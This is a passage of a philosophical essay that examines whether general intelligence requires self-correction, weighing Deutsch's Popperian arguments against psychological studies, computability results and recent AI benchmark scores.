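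If general intelligence means the ability to create explanations, the middle requirement holds by definition. The strong requirement nearly does too, since a mistaken standard for explanations that the machine couldn't change would eventually limit what it could explain. Critics can object that a definition can't establish what machines can do. Deutsch would answer that his definition marks a real difference, because the ability to create explanations sets people apart from everything else we know of.

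That answer is fair, but Deutsch also uses a wider definition. In the Oxford Martin School's version of his 2012 essay, he wrote that a program lacking even one cognitive ability characteristic of people would not be an AGI. By that definition, self-correction is no more necessary than any other such ability, including telling jokes. To justify singling it out, he has to show that the other abilities depend on it, which is what the argument from guessing is meant to show.

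### Knowledge that nobody criticised

Natural selection gave birds wings and eagles sharp eyes. Popper's followers accept that knowledge grew in this process, even though no bird criticized an idea. The LessWrong post *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* defines knowledge as information that solves a problem, and it counts the contents of a dog's genes as knowledge although no dog created them.

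Evolution by natural selection is compatible with the weak requirement, since death removes the variants that fail. It is a stronger objection to the middle requirement. If external selection could produce an eye, external training might produce a machine that does most intellectual work.

The best reply is that knowledge in genes is not explanatory. A bird's genes build a wing that produces lift, but they contain no explanation of why it does or what would happen in thinner air. Someone who understands lift can work that out without building anything, whereas a species would have to live in thinner air and lose the birds that failed. Selection also keeps only viable variants, so animals at every stage of the wing's evolution had to be able to survive, while a physicist can learn from five failed versions of a theory.

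This reply defends the self-correction requirement only in the explanation sense, since a customer who wants a working wing may not care whether the designer could explain it.

The reply also creates a difficulty for the post's author, who credits the dog's knowledge to evolution but AlphaGo's skill at Go to its programmers. One of the post's critics, discussing a similar argument in Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, joked that the developers must then be the best Go players in the world. In fact, the program played far better than they could. If selection can create knowledge that no organism had, then training can also create knowledge that the programmers lacked. It would follow that some things create knowledge of a limited kind, which the post's author denies.

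### Universal or nothing

According to the post, an entity can create either any possible knowledge or none. On this view, people are "universal knowledge creators", while dogs and AlphaGo create no knowledge. AI would therefore arrive in one jump, not through a series of programs that each solve a wider range of problems than the last.

The argument relies on an analogy with computers. A chip that can run any program costs so little that manufacturers put them in washing machines. In the same way, guessing and criticising work on every kind of problem, and restricting them to a few kinds would take extra work. So anything that can create some knowledge can probably create all of it.

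In Walker's podcast episode *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch recalled that half a century ago washing machines had custom electronics that could do nothing else, but general-purpose chips later became cheaper. Pinker, a psychologist, replied that nobody should try to run a video game on the washing machine's chip. He thinks that intelligence depends heavily on particular knowledge and goals, and that specialised systems are more efficient.

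Deutsch's own example counts against the claim that the ability to create knowledge is all-or-nothing. Washing machines ran on custom circuits for years, so limited circuits were clearly possible. Manufacturers stopped making them because universal chips became cheap. Nobody knows how to write a program for universal knowledge creation, so nobody can tell whether it would be cheaper than a limited one.

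People are also worse at correcting themselves than the word "universal" suggests. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. His rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Many students guessed a narrower rule, such as numbers going up by two, and tried sets like 8, 10, 12 that fitted their guess. Wason told them each time that the set fitted his rule, because any set that fits the narrower rule also fits his. Only a set that broke their own rule, such as 1, 2, 10, could have revealed their mistake. Six of the 29 found the rule without first announcing a wrong one.

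Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues found in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016) that people are stricter with other people's arguments than with their own. They had participants solve reasoning problems and justify their answers, then showed them one of their own arguments as if it were someone else's. Among those who did not notice the trick, more than half rejected the argument, and they did so more often when it was wrong. Tsui found a similar blind spot in language models.

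A believer in universality can accept both results. A slow computer is as universal as a fast one, and a person who corrects herself badly may likewise still be able to reach any explanation in time. Deutsch already needs this distinction between having an ability and using it well to explain the long stagnation of prehistory. He thinks people then had fully human minds, but writes that by the time they grew up they had "in effect been reduced to AIs". However, if the ability can stay hidden for so long, it is hard to say how anyone could show that a creature lacks it.

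One commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that some orcas catch seal pups by briefly stranding themselves on a beach. Only two groups are known to do this, and there is evidence that adults teach it to the young. A defender of the post guessed that the behavior was genetic, and added that an inborn program can store and use data, as an enemy in a video game does. Another critic had already complained that the argument was unfalsifiable, since its defenders could attribute any clever animal behavior to "some flexibility" in an inborn program. This complaint seems right unless the defenders say in advance what such a program could not learn.

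Another example was Adam, the robot that studied yeast genes. The commenter who raised it rated it only 1.1 on a scale from 1 to 10, but thought it created knowledge better than most people in a number of areas, although it would never run a nail salon. In reply, a defender proposed counting an entity as universal if it can create knowledge in several unrelated fields, such as chemistry, poetry, political campaigns and knitting. The post's author had also written that AlphaGo could not learn to ride a bicycle or post to LessWrong, and that a program able to do such things would already be fully universal.

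The all-or-nothing claim implies that a machine which creates something new in even one field is universal. A defender can answer that language models mostly reuse what people have created when they write forum posts, poems and computer programs. But Lean has checked proofs by OpenAI's unreleased model of results that apparently nobody had proved before. The defender must either call that model universal, deny that such a proof is new knowledge, or give up the claim. Giving it up seems most reasonable. The post's author had already weakened it slightly by offering to say that other entities have "zero—or approximately zero" potential to create knowledge.

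The middle requirement does not need the all-or-nothing claim, but without it the requirement has to specify how much correction is enough. A machine that repairs a fifth of its errors corrects itself, as Wason's students did, but it may still fail at long tasks. The requirement also cannot set a higher standard for machines than people meet, and people do much of their correcting by arguing with one another.

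### Errors that no program can find

No hospital can have a checking program that correctly determines, for every possible dosing program, whether it always prints the right dose. Take any program P, and write a second program that runs P, ignores the result, and then calculates doses correctly. The second program prints the right doses if P stops and prints nothing if P never stops. A perfect checker could therefore be used to determine whether any program eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs.

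Rice's theorem, which H. G. Rice published in 1953, covers every yes-or-no question about what a program computes. Unless the answer is the same for all programs, no program can answer the question correctly for every program. So no program can find all the errors in programs, including its own.

The theorem does not prevent useful checking. A checker may return "don't know", or it may be right about every program that a hospital uses. People can prove that a particular program is correct, as they have for a C compiler.

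A person who learns from experience can change her mind, and *Computability Limits of Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Leshem, 2026) analyzes how much this ability helps in overcoming computability limits. A program receives independent measurements of the same quantity, one at a time, and answers a yes-or-no question about the true average. It may revise its answer at any time, and it succeeds if, with probability 1, it gives only finitely many wrong answers.

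The starting point is a procedure that Thomas Cover published in 1973 for identifying an average that is a fraction:

1. List all the fractions in some order, for example 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3 and so on.
2. After *n* measurements, draw an interval around their average. It extends (1 + α)√(2*s*² log log *n* / *n*) in each direction, where *s* is the standard deviation of the measurements and α is a small positive number.
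3. Guess the first fraction on the list that lies inside the interval.
4. Repeat as more measurements arrive.

The interval shrinks, but slowly enough that from some point on it always contains the true average. If that average is 1/3, the earlier fractions 0, 1 and 1/2 eventually fall outside the interval, and the guess stays at 1/3 for good. Also limiting how far down the list the program looks at each stage lets it recognise almost all averages that are not fractions. The program can never determine that it has made its last mistake, because the next measurement might always change its guess.

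Leshem then asked which properties of the fraction a program can also settle in this way. If every computer program is given a number, a tester can settle whether the program with the same number as the true average ever stops. The tester answers no, runs the program, and changes its answer to yes if the program stops. But no tester can settle whether that program stops on every possible input, because no computer can settle this for every program, even if it can change its answer finitely many times.

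Leshem proved that, for fractions, a test on data exists if and only if a program can settle the property for each fraction on the list while changing its answer only finitely many times. For the "only if" half, he imagines feeding a working test the same fraction over and over. The test's answers then settle the property without any real data, so data cannot help with a property that no program can settle in this way.

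Leshem presents the result as a limit on Popperian optimism, since some questions stay open no matter how long a program guesses and tests. But Popper and Deutsch never required complete error detection. A fallibilist expects some errors to survive every test, and Cover's program fits that view because it eventually settles on the right answer but can never confirm that it has. Leshem also assumes that physical experiments have computable outcomes, and Deutsch thinks that a computer could simulate everything a brain does. If both are right, the same limits apply to people, and requiring intelligence to find every error would rule out human intelligence too.

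All three requirements are therefore still tenable, provided that a machine has to find errors but not every error. The limits do affect how a machine could meet the strong requirement. When it replaces one of its own checking methods, it cannot in general prove that the new method is right in every case. It has to try the method out and remain ready to replace it again.

### A thermostat corrects errors

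A thermostat corrects errors by switching the heating on or off to reduce the difference between the temperature and a setting, but it understands nothing. This example shows that the phrase "corrects errors" means little by itself. It does not refute any of the requirements, since nobody claims that error correction is enough for general intelligence.

Some simple devices even locate and repair errors. To protect a message against noise, a sender can transmit each digit three times, so that 0 becomes 000. If noise turns this into 010, the receiver takes the majority and changes the middle digit back to 0. If noise changes two digits and 110 arrives, the receiver wrongly changes it to 111. The method assumes that noise rarely changes two digits out of three, and the receiver cannot detect that this assumption is false.

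The thermostat has a similar fault. If the sun shines on its sensor, it may read 24 degrees in a room at 17 and turn the heating off. It has no way to correct that reading, whereas a person with cold hands would suspect the sensor. The middle requirement therefore has to cover a machine's beliefs about the world, including the readings and assumptions it relies on, and kinds of error that nobody listed beforehand, so neither device meets it.

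In a conversation with Pinker, Deutsch argued that nobody can tell in advance what knowledge a problem will need. In 1900 no one would have named the uranium atom as the key to generating electricity, so a machine that could not think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Pinker accepted that a machine might need unlimited knowledge, but asked why it would also need unlimited goals, since a thermostat has a goal without any moral views. Deutsch replied that a thermostat is not creative. A creative machine in 1900, he said, would have had to choose between steam, electrochemistry and solar energy, and for that it would need values it could change.

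The uranium example is a good argument for an open range of hypotheses, which is one part of the strong requirement. The choice between steam and solar energy is a weaker argument for changeable goals, because an engineer can change her mind about it while her only goal remains cheap electricity.

### The record since 2012

In his 2012 essay, Deutsch wrote that the field of AGI had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, and he blamed bad philosophy. He thought nobody could even begin to guess what an AGI program would have to do without Popper's theory of knowledge.

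Scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much has changed in the performance sense. The test, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of small interactive games in which players have to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. People can solve all the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In September the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

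A harness is the software that connects the model to the game. The foundation compares other models with the 62.7% figure because it comes from a harness that is the same for every company's models. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed to manage the text the model works with. A player who learns by trial has to keep track of failed guesses, so some of the difference may come from software that helps with this. The foundation does not claim that Astra is an AGI.

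FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) puts the best Tier 4 score at about 5% in July 2025 and at 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch published an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. This is a good example of what the strong requirement is about, since the errors were in a standard for judging answers.

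The claim of no progress is therefore no longer tenable in the performance sense. Deutsch can reply that both tests resemble chess, because FrontierMath problems have known answers and the games have aims that their designers chose. This reply works better for FrontierMath than for the games, where a player has to form a theory of how each game works and drop it when a move fails. That looks like conjecture and refutation, although in very small worlds. In the larger simulated world of Li and colleagues, Astra never proposed the hidden individuals that explained its observations.

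Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, answered Deutsch's essay in 2012 in *The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet*. He agreed that AGI was possible and that it differed from programs built for one purpose. But he blamed the slow progress on weak computers, a lack of money, and the difficulty of getting many complicated components to work together. Computing power and funding have since grown enormously, and AI performance has improved with them, although the field has not generally adopted Popper's philosophy. This supports Goertzel's first two points. His third has less support, because much of the progress came from training single large networks, though agents do combine a model with other tools.

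Popper's followers can say that developers adopted his method without the philosophy, by letting models try many answers and rewarding those that passed a test. Even if that is true, developers did not need the philosophy, which counts against Deutsch's diagnosis of what was holding AI back. Self-correction could still be a requirement, since the successful systems may have needed a good deal of it.

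In 2019 Deutsch was sceptical of formal tests for AGI. The Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a program from a person by conversation, needs a judge who can already think, and he saw no reason to believe that a program that fools the judge for longer is closer to being a person. A test of disobedience would be paradoxical, because the most disobedient program might refuse to take it. He agreed with Turing that we would recognise an AGI when we saw one, but thought this would not help anyone build one.

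Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pressed Deutsch on the point in a public conversation, which SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates to 24 September 2025. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it solves quantum gravity* quotes him asking Deutsch to suppose that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would unite gravity with quantum physics. The model could also tell the story of how it did so, including why it had chosen that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He said that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story" and that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations.

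This answer gives his view some content because it describes a possible outcome he would accept. But a story is weak evidence by itself. Language models can explain their mistakes fluently without having identified the cause, so physicists would also want records of the work, including the abandoned guesses and the reasons for abandoning them. They would also have to find out who chose the problem. If an engineer had asked for a theory of quantum gravity, the model could still explain very well why the problem matters, but it would not have chosen the problem itself.

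### What would refute the requirement?

Some Popperian claims about AI have been open to refutation. In *A Popperian Falsification of Artificial Intelligence*, Meyer (2018) argued that AI had already failed as a theory in the 1970s. He predicted that chess programs would run into the explosive growth in possible positions, so that more and more of the best players would beat them. Instead, the programs kept improving, and even the world champion would now expect to lose a match against one.

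The statement that every general intelligence corrects itself has the same logical form as the statement that all swans are white. One general intelligence that did not correct itself would refute it, but only if we could recognise it as a general intelligence by some other sign. In the performance sense we can, because we judge the machine by its work. Each requirement, limited to machines that somebody could build, then rules something out:

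| Requirement | What would refute it in the performance sense |
|---|---|
| Weak | A machine does most intellectual work although nothing has ever corrected its errors, in training or in use |
| Middle | A machine does most intellectual work while people or fixed outside tests find all its errors |
| Strong | A machine does most intellectual work, including original science, with standards, goals and a range of hypotheses that never change |

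The first observation is very unlikely, since training itself corrects errors. The second is more worth testing. Researchers could take a machine that does the work and let it revise only when an outside check has failed. If its results stayed as good, the middle requirement would be false. Kang and colleagues ran a small version of this test by stopping a model at its first answer, which lowered its accuracy in mathematics by about four points. A full test would also have to prevent the corrections the model made before reaching that answer, which they could not do.

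The strong requirement would take the longest to refute. A machine could do good science for years within a fixed range of hypotheses before it met a problem that required a hypothesis outside that range, as physics did with the orbit of Mercury. A defender of the requirement could always ask for more time, so both sides would have to agree beforehand on how long the test should last.

In the explanation sense, no observation could refute the middle requirement, because nobody would count a machine without self-correction as an AGI. Popper thought such a claim could still have value. He held that experiments cannot refute philosophical theories, but that we can criticise them by asking what problem they solve and whether they solve it better than their rivals. But observations cannot support a claim that no observation could refute, so a follower of Deutsch who relies on the definition cannot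 also cite the failures of today's programs as evidence for the requirement.

Even if AGI is defined by the ability to create new explanations, Deutsch's diagnosis of the field could still be refuted. He wrote that a single idea might stand between us and AGI, and that progress in philosophy had to come first. His diagnosis would be wrong if developers produced a machine that created new explanations in one field after another by enlarging and training the systems they already had.
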